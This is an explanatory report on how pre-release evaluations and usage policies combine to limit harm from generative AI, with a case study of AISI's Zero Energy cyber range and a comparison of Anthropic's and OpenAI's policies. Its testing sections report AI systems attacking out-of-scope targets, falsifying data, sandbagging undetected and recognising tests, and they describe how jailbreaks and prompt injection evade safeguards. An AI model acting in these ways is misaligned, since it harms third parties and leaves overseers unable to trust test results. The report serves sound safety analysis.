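# Model evaluations and usage policies: how they combine to limit harm from generative AI

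## What are model evaluations and usage policies, and why use both?

Companies that build generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code or sound on request) try to limit its harm mainly through model evaluations and usage policies. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation done before users get access is called a pre-deployment evaluation. A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, is the developer's set of binding rules on what people may do with the model.

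Four parties have a role in limiting harm from generative AI. The developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains the model and writes the usage policy. A deployer is a business or public body that builds on the model or offers it to others. For example, a bank is a deployer if its customer chatbot runs on another company's model. The user types the requests. A regulator is a public authority that can impose duties on the other parties and punish breaches. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) argued in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* that developers are well placed to examine what a system can do, while the makers of applications and public authorities can better judge how a feature affects different groups of users.

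### Three kinds of test, and one kind of contract

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers turn off its safeguards and try to get its best performance. For example, a tester might give the model a copy of a small shop's website and ask it to break into the customer database, with as many attempts as it needs.

A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do in ordinary or tempting situations. For example, a tester might write a prompt in which a user shares a business plan with an obvious arithmetic error and mentions how proud they are of it. The tester runs the prompt many times and counts how often the model points out the error and how often it only offers praise.

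A safeguard evaluation measures how well refusals, filters and monitoring withstand attempts to misuse the model. For example, a tester asks how to get into a neighbour's email account, is refused, and then asks again in the past tense or in a less common language. Both methods have worked on real models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to prepare.

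A usage policy binds users by contract. Klyman explains in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* that developers write the rules into their terms of service or the model's licence, and can then limit or ban the accounts of people who break them. Klyman distinguishes this from a model behaviour policy, which governs the model itself. Developers enforce a behaviour policy by training the model to refuse certain requests, or by adding a classifier, a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks forbidden ones. The two policies often differ. For example, many developers train their models to be polite but do not forbid users from generating rude text.

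### From a model to a harm

Several things must happen in sequence before a model contributes to deliberate harm. Suppose a fraudster wants a firm's customers to pay fake invoices.

| Link in the chain | The invoice fraud | What testing contributes | What a usage policy contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ability exists | The model can write a convincing invoice and cover letter | Capability evaluations measure it | Nothing directly |
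| Someone seeks to use it | The fraudster opens an account | Nothing: the testers supply the requests themselves | Some deterrence, for people with an account or a contract to lose |
| The system complies | The model writes the letter | Propensity and safeguard evaluations estimate how often this happens | A definition of what refusals and filters should block |
| Nobody intervenes | The account stays open | Safeguard evaluations can probe the monitoring | Grounds for reviewing and closing the account |
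| Damage follows | A customer pays | Very little | Very little: banks, mail filters and police act here |

Risk analysts call such a sequence a risk pathway. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes tracing it forward from an ability or backward from the damage.

Some invented numbers show why the chain is useful. Suppose fraudsters make 10,000 attempts a year, the model complies with one in ten, monitoring misses half of those, and one in a hundred of the missed attempts causes a loss. That gives 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01, or five losses a year. Halving any one of the fractions halves the total, so a developer can get the same reduction from better refusals or better monitoring, whichever costs less. If the model lacks the ability the fraudsters need, refusals and monitoring hardly matter.

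Multiplying the fractions works only if each one describes the cases that got past the previous barrier, and those cases are not typical. Someone patient enough to get around a model's refusals probably also knows to spread the work over several accounts. Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policy, but "defence-in-depth" as they describe it requires the layers to be independent, so that one still works when another fails.

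The developer has little control over the last link. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked argument for the safety of a hypothetical deployment, similarly separates the developer's safeguards from measures elsewhere in society. The developer's safeguards make evasion harder, while the wider measures, such as hardening critical infrastructure, make attempts less likely to succeed or reduce the damage when they do.

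### Why neither is enough alone

A nurse and a poisoner might both ask at what dose a common heart drug becomes dangerous and what the early signs of overdose are. The correct answer is the same for both, and a test of the model can establish only that the model gives it. The model has not malfunctioned when it answers the poisoner. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that the user supplies the harmful objective and the system follows instructions. A developer could train the model to refuse both people, but that would deny the answer to nurses, who far outnumber poisoners.

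A usage policy can separate harmful uses from legitimate ones where a model evaluation cannot, because the policy regulates the user's purpose. Reviewers enforcing it can also look beyond a single question to everything asked from an account over several weeks, and sometimes to the scam or attack that resulted.

Rules without tests have the opposite weakness, because they don't measure what the model can do. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibits both academic dishonesty and weapons development, but a developer also needs to know how good the current model is at chemistry to decide where its reviewers should spend their time. Watching for would-be bioterrorists is mostly wasted effort if the model cannot help with a pathogen, but if it can, missing one of them could matter more than missing every cheating student.

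Usage policies also depend on people's willingness to follow them. Klyman thinks a clear policy can still help where enforcement is patchy, since most companies and users are not bad actors and may respect it. Enforcing the policy against the rest may require monitoring users closely, which reduces their privacy, or accepting that models will refuse more legitimate requests.

Model evaluations and usage policies also inform each other. Klyman cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, which describes using the company's acceptable use policy to test whether the model wrongly treats harmless requests as violations.

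Besides intent, a test of the model leaves out who will act on an answer, which can determine whether it causes harm that nobody intended. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium and high vulnerability. Another AI model scored each answer for safety on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once with a profile provided. For highly vulnerable users, the scores for the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). Adding up to five facts about the user to the question did not close the gap.

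The researchers did not check the AI judge against a large set of human ratings, and they advise trusting the direction of the effect more than its size. Still, the direction was the same for all three models and in both subjects. A usage policy doesn't help much here either, because the user has broken no rule by asking.

### Does safety belong to the model?

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more broadly in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil, that with a few exceptions, nobody can ask or answer a safety question about a model without specifying where and how people will use it. Their best example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant malicious software. A phishing email is an ordinary email that mentions a deadline and asks the reader to click a link. The malicious part is the page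 behind the link, which the model never receives, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. They think testers should look for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, instead of asking whether someone can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes.

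*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes that traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes road layout and weather, whereas work on the most advanced AI models typically considers factors beyond any specific application. Existing safety evaluations mostly examined capability when Weidinger and Isaac reported on a survey of them in 2023: 85.6% examined capability, 9.1% examined how people interact with the system, and 5.3% examined effects on society at large.

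In a May 2024 reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe accepts many of the points but rejects the blanket conclusion. Some safeguards make sense for the model and others for the system or its setting, and it takes judgement to tell which.

The case for model-level safeguards is strongest for abilities that are dangerous for almost anyone to have. Suppose a model has 100 million users and one in ten million, or ten people in total, wants to cause mass death. Catching eight out of ten would be a good result against phishing gangs, but here it would be a failure because the remaining two could still cause mass death. If few people need the ability for innocent purposes, removing it or refusing every request for it also has little downside.

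Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this reasoning. They exempt child sexual abuse material from their rule because it is wrong however it is used. They also call a blanket refusal to generate nude images a worthwhile tradeoff, even though the model cannot tell whether the person depicted consented. The two sides are therefore closer than their papers' titles suggest, since both weigh the harm a refusal prevents against the legitimate use it blocks, and that balance differs by ability.

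They still disagree on facts about particular abilities, and here the 2024 essay is partly out of date. It argued that the information relevant to biological weapons was already online and that the hard part was laboratory work. However, Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This makes the confident version of the argument hard to defend for biology, although it falls well short of showing that the models give such help. The phishing example still holds.

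A developer that bans a use in its policy must still design for the people who will ignore the ban. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute compares AI developers to car makers, who must account for failures that arise from "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle whether or not a contract forbids it.

### What it means to bound harm

No combination of tests and rules eliminates harm from a widely used model. The realistic aim is to keep the likelihood and severity of harm under a stated level. This is what risk management ordinarily means in other industries, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) applies the same meaning to AI. The risk that remains after all the safeguards and rules are in place is called residual risk.

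Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how a developer might argue that misuse risk is "tolerably low". The simplest argument is that the model lacks the necessary ability, and capability evaluations can support this claim. If the model has that ability, the developer has to show that its safeguards prevent misuse. Society can also prepare, for instance by using AI to strengthen its defences.

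When the goal is to bound harm, one successful misuse does not show that the bound has failed, any more than one car crash shows that a road fails its engineers' safety standard. A year without a disaster is also weak evidence about one that the developer expects once in a century. Nor is a test score a bound. Ziosi and colleagues stress that capability assessments describe what a model can do and cannot by themselves express risk, which also depends on the later steps in the chain.

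The weak point is the stated level, which developers mostly choose themselves. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate that choice before release. Some companies describe their tolerance in terms of marginal risk, the amount a new model adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. This measure is sensible for a single release but can mislead over a series, because the total risk can climb even if each model adds only a little.

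### How the two mechanisms developed

OpenAI at first required developers to get approval for their apps. According to its policy changelog, the company clarified in February 2021 that its models could not be used to generate tweets or Instagram posts, and added detailed case-by-case requirements the following month. By March 2022 the approval process was called App Review. On 25 October 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval after submitting an app for review, and on 9 November, three weeks before releasing ChatGPT, it replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring.

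A forum thread titled *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI* gives the company's reasoning, which was that monitoring would be "more effective at preventing misuse while reducing up-front friction for developers". Both claims have some merit. A reviewer who approves an application knows only what its maker says it is for, whereas monitoring shows what people do with it, though only after they have started using it.

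Published usage policies were becoming the norm at the same time. In 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs jointly advised developers of language models to publish usage guidelines that prohibit material harm. Stanford researchers checked ten leading developers for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) and found that all ten disclosed which uses they permitted, restricted or prohibited. Only three disclosed how they enforced these rules, and the researchers did not count a statement that only reserved the right to close accounts.

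Developers began to document their testing. They had already published model cards, short documents on a model's intended uses and limitations, for some years. They then added system cards, which are fuller reports on a model's tests, results and safeguards. OpenAI issued one for its image generator DALL-E 3 in 2023. Developers later introduced frontier safety frameworks, in which they set capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability) in advance and promise particular safeguards if a model reaches them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

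OpenAI has since gone back to requiring permission for some uses. Under the policy that took effect on 20 November 2026, it requires prior approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement work and for services that give third parties direct access to its models. It may also grant partners exceptions to other rules case by case.

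## What do tests before release measure, and what can they rule out?

Pre-deployment evaluations are much better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one. A single success can prove that the ability exists, but a model may fail only because the testers didn't try hard enough.

### How testers measure a dangerous ability

Testers start with a threat model, a description of who might do harm, by what means and to whom. In cybersecurity, the person might be a criminal with little technical skill who wants to take over a company's network. In biology, it might be someone with a degree but no laboratory experience who wants to reproduce a known pathogen. What counts as help depends on who the person is. A clear explanation of a textbook method would not help a professional virologist, but it might get the graduate past the first obstacle.

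Testers can't run a real attack, so they need a stand-in task. The simplest one for cybersecurity is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a program to find a hidden piece of text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, says that even expert-level exercises test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first exploring the network to fully taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it.

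AISI has studied more than 30 advanced systems, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers chemistry and biology as well as cyber. Biology has no good equivalent of a cyber range. Testers can instead ask the model why an experiment went wrong, or watch volunteers use its advice to carry out a harmless procedure that takes similar skills. Both tests are still far from building a weapon, because a person would have to do the dangerous laboratory work.

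Testers next try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. With the safeguards off, they write careful instructions, give the model tools such as a command line, and allow repeated attempts. They also set a budget, usually in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

Testers need something to compare a score with. AISI grades its cyber tasks by the kind of person who could do them, from a technical non-expert to an expert. A biology tester might instead give the model to half of a group of volunteers and only a search engine to the other half. The difference in how well the two halves perform, called uplift, is closer to the threat model than the score of a model working alone. But uplift is expensive to measure, and a study with 20 volunteers can easily miss a real difference.

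Finally, someone has to judge whether the result crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two such thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets given only a broad goal.

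No test has a pass mark that corresponds to words like "many" or "hardened". While it was still testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model met the Critical level. By the model's release on 3 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) stated that it did. Developers had used the weaker standard of "cannot rule out" for biology in 2025, and they had good reason to, because the stand-in tasks there are poor.

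### The Zero Energy network

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit a way into a company network by itself when nobody has planted one.

The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research divisions, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and software that monitors each machine for attacks. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test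 in five hours*.

In each run, the model had a computer connected to the network but no login for the company's systems. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows machines. AISI supplied only that objective (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. One run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

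The older GPT-5.6 Sol served as a control and failed every time. Its failures suggest that the designers had not overlooked an easy way in, because Sol would probably have found it too. The two newer models also did things AISI had not seen in its ranges before. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

Several of the conditions favoured the attacker:

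- AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what a member of the public could get the models to do.
- Nobody was defending the network. The protective software ran automatically, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network. They could reach protected services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing computers, as AISI had intended.
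- One of Windows' built-in protections for passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

Of these, the router mistake most weakens any claim that the whole network was hardened, since the models skipped its outer layer. It matters less for the inner services, where the models still had to find a new way in. Zero Energy also lacked things that might help an attacker at a real company, such as employees to deceive and forgotten old servers. AISI adds that better tools, a larger budget or a person steering the model could all improve on these results, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

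AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results fit the part of the rating's definition that covers new attacks on a hardened target from a broad goal, and a model needs to meet only one part. They provide less evidence about whether the models can find unknown flaws in many real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment that includes real software and hardware, is more informative on that question. In that assessment, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, "Elite".

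The National Cyber Security Centre advised companies to reassess their resilience now, which seems right even though the test was artificial. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that no model had completed The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network, until April.

### What a model tends to do, and what it refuses

Zero Energy measured what the models could do when given a single-minded goal and no safeguards. A propensity evaluation needs instead to give the model an opportunity to misbehave without pushing it to.

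Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested how it behaved when something blocked it from finishing a task. One test used the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag exercises. OpenAI hid a second copy of the answer in a nearby part of the test infrastructure, which the model had no permission to attack. The temptation was realistic because earlier OpenAI models had exploited Hugging Face, a real website where people share AI models, while working on difficult ExploitGym problems.

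| Situation | What counted as failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has just blocked an action as unsafe | Retrying the action or evading the block | 5% | 0% |
| An access error or policy warning appears | Finding another way to do the task | 64% | 19% |
| The answer to a very hard problem sits on a forbidden server | Mounting a substantial attack on the server | 55.4% | 0% |
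| A message board contains instructions to act improperly | Following the instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Office software, with ambiguous instructions | Any harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised payment | 18.8% | 3.4% |

These are large improvements, and OpenAI built the tests in the table's first two rows after Astra had finished training, so the model could not have trained on them. However, AISI got a different result when it created a similar temptation. It gave Astra difficult simulated security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 samples, or 12%, Astra went after targets outside the challenge. In some cases it invented identities and tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, this fell to 2 of 500 samples.

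In both tests, a model stuck on a hacking problem could cheat by attacking something else. OpenAI's test produced no attacks and the other produced dozens, so OpenAI was right to caution that its result "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary".

In refusal tests, testers send requests for forbidden help and count how often the model provides it. OpenAI draws many of these requests from conversations that its earlier models handled badly, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. It also checks how often the model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. In some of the harder conversations, no single message is alarming, and the model has to infer from the whole exchange that the user may be planning violence or self-harm.

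A refusal score doesn't measure how much damage a failure could do. OpenAI reported before the release that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to get around its training, while Sol refused 59%. But Astra is more dangerous when it complies, because it can break into networks that Sol cannot. OpenAI also cautions that attackers built a similar set of prompts specifically to defeat earlier models, so those models' low scores on that set are expected.

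Safety tests don't rank models very consistently. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared how four benchmarks ranked twelve models. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), which is no better than chance. Four benchmarks are a small sample, but a developer that reports only one of them could easily pick one on which its model does well.

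### What a clean result can prove

Suppose a tester runs 3,000 random trials and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of a single clean trial is 1 − *p*, and the chance of 3,000 clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^3000. The usual convention is to find the value of *p* that would make such a lucky streak only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

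If a model completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials the bound is 0.1%, so a service that handles a billion requests could still have as many as a million failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

A smaller test of Astra could easily have missed a rare failure. The outside evaluator Apollo Research gave the model a simulated research task, and Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). If Apollo had stopped after 500 runs, it would have had about a 43% chance of seeing no falsification. In another 20,000 runs, Apollo explained in the prompt what harm false data would do, and Astra falsified none. This is much stronger evidence than zero cases in 500 runs would have been. It puts an upper bound of 0.015% on the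 rate, but only for this task with that explanation in the prompt.

Few evaluators report this kind of uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The same arithmetic applies to successes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, a rate that would still be dangerous for a company under attack.

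The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, but testers often run a few scenarios many times. If 3,000 trials consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the model behaves consistently within each scenario, the trials amount to only 30 independent cases, and the upper bound is about 10%.

To get closer to real use, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra produce the next turn of each in a simulated workspace. A monitor flagged 34 of the results as serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, compared with 73 for Sol. It flagged none as part of a broader misaligned plan, so the rule of three puts the upper bound for flags of that kind at about 55 per million tasks. The bound is informative about use by OpenAI's own engineers, but OpenAI notes that outside users do different things.

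None of this applies to people who choose their prompts to defeat the system. If one phrasing in a million gets a model to give forbidden help, a tester who samples 3,000 phrasings at random will almost certainly miss it. An attacker who finds it can reuse it and post it online for others. The failure rate is then close to 100% for anyone who uses that phrasing, even though it is still one in a million over random prompts.

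Persistence also helps an attacker who has found nothing yet. OpenAI tested Astra against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as web pages. Astra withstood 99.79% of these attacks. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 would still have an 88% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers can do better because they learn from each failure.

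Developers respond by measuring resistance to a persistent attacker instead of an average one. OpenAI runs automated attackers that adjust their strategy during the conversation, and counts the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt allowed. The security company Gray Swan tested hidden instructions with up to 15 attempts per scenario. The estimated attack success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. These figures are more relevant to misuse than results from a random sample, but a better attacker might succeed more often.

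### Why testers may get the wrong answer

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task leading models can complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months three months earlier. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the February estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. The model succeeded every time, but with the smaller limit AISI would very probably have recorded a string of failures.

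Developers' best response is to act before the evidence is complete, as OpenAI did when it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. This works well for a model whose test results are near a threshold, but offers no protection if weak elicitation makes the model appear far below it.

Tests also become less informative over time. Once the best models all score near the top, a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, a problem known as saturation. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's launch, Astra scored 100% on a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench but only 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Some of that gap may come from older vulnerabilities that were in the model's training data, in which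 case the 100% partly reflected memory.

Developers retire old tests and write harder ones, and OpenAI has dropped several prompt-injection tests for this reason. But models can solve the harder tests sooner than expected. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". It took five months to build, and the first models to solve it did so in every completed run.

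Models that recognise a test are a harder problem, because running more trials doesn't help. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently after release. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

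Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. In AISI's test with access to the open internet, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it may have attacked outside targets only because it thought nobody could get hurt. AISI is cautious about this explanation because, in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went beyond what they were allowed to do.

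OpenAI has responded by making tests resemble real work. When it replayed past coding tasks, Astra showed signs of test awareness in only 9.6% of attempts. After OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is the best evidence that Astra's improvement isn't just a response to being tested.

But the method catches only suspicions that the model writes down, and OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. A low score and innocent-looking reasoning are therefore weaker evidence than they used to be. OpenAI has seen this mostly under instruction, so it doesn't show that Astra hides its abilities by choice.

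Outside testers also get little time. Apollo had three days with Astra, and high-volume access for only two of them. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its launch. The median run by the earlier GPT-6 Astra took almost two days, so a tester who finds a mistake in the set-up may not have time to start again.

Besides relying on outsiders, OpenAI carries out its own attacks before release and keeps measuring the same categories of behaviour afterwards. Mistakes still get through. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests 19 days after release because it had configured the tests wrongly. A similar error in a test for dangerous abilities would be more serious, because it could lead OpenAI to release a model with the wrong safeguards.

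Even a correct result applies only to the version and settings that the testers used. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that when AISI tested a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, its score on The Last Ones rose from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. With so few runs, chance alone could easily produce a gap that size. But the later version also solved an industrial control range in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had solved it.

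Instructions can matter as much as the version. In OpenAI's office tests, telling Sol when it must ask for the user's approval cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. A business that builds on a model without such an instruction is therefore using something riskier than the default OpenAI tested. The amount of text matters too. Li and colleagues cite research in which models' refusal rates shifted by 30–70% once they were working with more than 100,000 tokens.

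OpenAI updates a model's system card when it builds new products on that model. On 29 September it added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. It also looks for signs of misalignment in all outside use of Astra that involves tools, so it may notice behaviour that only appears under conditions nobody tested.

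## What do usage policies forbid, and who decides?

Anthropic and OpenAI forbid many of the same uses, including fraud, malicious software and child sexual abuse material. They differ more on election campaigns, police work, gambling and erotic fiction. Each company writes its own rules and can change them at about a month's notice, as both did in late 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, and OpenAI's on 20 November.

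| What a customer wants to do | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Write an erotic story about two adults | Forbidden | No general ban |
| Run a poker site for real money | No specific ban where it is legal | Forbidden |
| Write honest campaign letters tailored to each voter | No specific ban, if the campaign doesn't hide who or what wrote them | Forbidden as political campaigning |
| Rank job applicants | A qualified person must review the ranking, and the employer must tell applicants about the AI | A person must review decisions that materially affect applicants |
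| Suggest whom the police should investigate | Forbidden | Needs OpenAI's approval and human review |

### Bans for everyone

Anthropic's usage policy starts with 15 sections of prohibitions that apply to every user, from a student on the free app to a bank that uses Claude through a cloud provider. OpenAI's list is shorter and often names a forbidden use in a few words.

The difference in length matters to people whose work is close to what the policies forbid, because a shorter rule leaves more to the judgement of whoever enforces it. Suppose a firm hires a security consultant to break into its network and report the weak points. Anthropic gives eight examples of forbidden hacking but expressly permits security testing that the system's owner has authorised. OpenAI forbids the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system" and does not mention the owner's permission. Both companies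 would probably allow the consultant's work, but under OpenAI's policy the consultant has to infer that.

### Conditions on high-risk uses

Some uses can hurt people badly when the model is wrong but are too useful to ban. Anthropic names 11 such areas, including medicine, credit, housing and employment, and sets conditions on them. If a landlord uses Claude to rank rental applications, a qualified person with the authority to change the ranking must review it before the landlord acts on it. The landlord must also tell applicants that AI was involved, but doesn't have to name the model.

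The conditions apply to advice or decisions about a particular person. Claude can explain how eviction law works without a lawyer reviewing the answer. If a business uses Claude to advise a tenant on whether to withhold next month's rent, a qualified person has to check the advice before the tenant receives it.

Anthropic also lets a business skip the review for some decisions that wholly favour the person concerned. An insurer can let Claude approve a claim in full, but a partial payment still needs a reviewer. This makes sense because a mistaken payment costs the insurer money, while a mistaken refusal could leave a sick person without treatment.

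OpenAI similarly forbids automating high-stakes actions without human review in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and migration. Unlike Anthropic's, its usage policy has no general rule that the person affected must be told about the AI. It does require a licensed professional's "appropriate involvement" when someone builds a tool to give others tailored advice that needs a licence.

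The weak point of both policies is the quality of the review. A recruiter who approves 300 rankings in an afternoon has technically reviewed them all. Anthropic requires the review to be meaningful, but the developer usually can't see how the recruiter does it.

Anthropic has also changed who gets this protection. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the conditions to output that reaches consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. The 2026 version instead applies them to output that advises or decides about an individual. That test suits hiring software better, since an employer may never show applicants the ranking used to reject them.

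The newest conditions apply when Claude controls equipment that could injure someone and no person approves each action. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. If the connection to Claude drops, the equipment must stop or hold a safe state. Limits on things like speed, force or dose must come from the equipment or from a controller separate from the model.

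A warehouse robot arm, for example, might have to move slowly near people. If the speed limit exists only in the model's instructions, someone could trick the model into ignoring the limit by printing a hidden instruction on a parcel label. A limit built into the arm's controller holds whatever the model outputs. This rule is one of the few in either policy that require a safeguard to work independently of the model.

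### Agents, children and abuse of the platform

Anthropic holds users responsible for what their agents do through browsers, tools and connected systems. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen 2026) points out that a business can't excuse itself by saying the agent acted on its own initiative. This rule is strict, because agents sometimes cross boundaries without being asked, as OpenAI's Astra did when AISI gave it hard security challenges. But the business decides what the agent can reach, so it is better placed than anyone else to prevent the damage.

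Businesses must also disclose at the start of a chat, or in the product's interface, that a customer-facing chatbot is an AI.

OpenAI's usage policy includes detailed rules to protect children. It bans using the company's services to promote unhealthy dieting or dangerous challenges to minors, or to engage them in sexual or violent roleplay. Anthropic bans the sexual exploitation of minors in its main policy, but puts most of its rules for children's products in a separate help article.

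Both companies forbid abuse of their own platforms. Anthropic bans opening several accounts to avoid detection and returning under a new name after a ban. It also bans jailbreaking (crafting requests to get around a model's safeguards) without its permission. These rules help enforce all the others, since closing a fraudster's account achieves little if the fraudster can open another.

Some platform rules also restrict people who want to check the developers' work. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing", so university researchers who probe its refusals without an invitation break the policy, whatever their intent. Klyman warned in 2024 that strict enforcement can hinder research.

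The companies' commercial interests are easiest to see in the rules on training other models. Anthropic forbids using Claude's output to train any AI model without its permission. OpenAI forbids using its models to help train substitutes for them, arguing that a copy can acquire dangerous abilities without the safeguards. This is a real risk, but the ban also applies to competitors with excellent safeguards and does not apply to dangerous models that do not compete with OpenAI's products.

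### Purpose, content, sector or effect

A rule can depend on the user's purpose, the output's content, the customer's industry, or the resulting effects. That choice determines who gets caught by mistake and how easily anyone can detect a breach.

| The rule depends on | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Anthropic forbids unmasking an anonymous account in order to harass its owner | A stalker can claim to be a journalist |
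| Content | Anthropic forbids depictions of sex acts | A filter can find them, but the ban also stops a novelist |
| Sector | Anthropic's 2023 policy forbade most law enforcement applications | Harmless office work needs a list of exceptions |
| Effect | OpenAI requires human review of automated steps that materially affect someone's rights or safety | The customer has to predict the effect |

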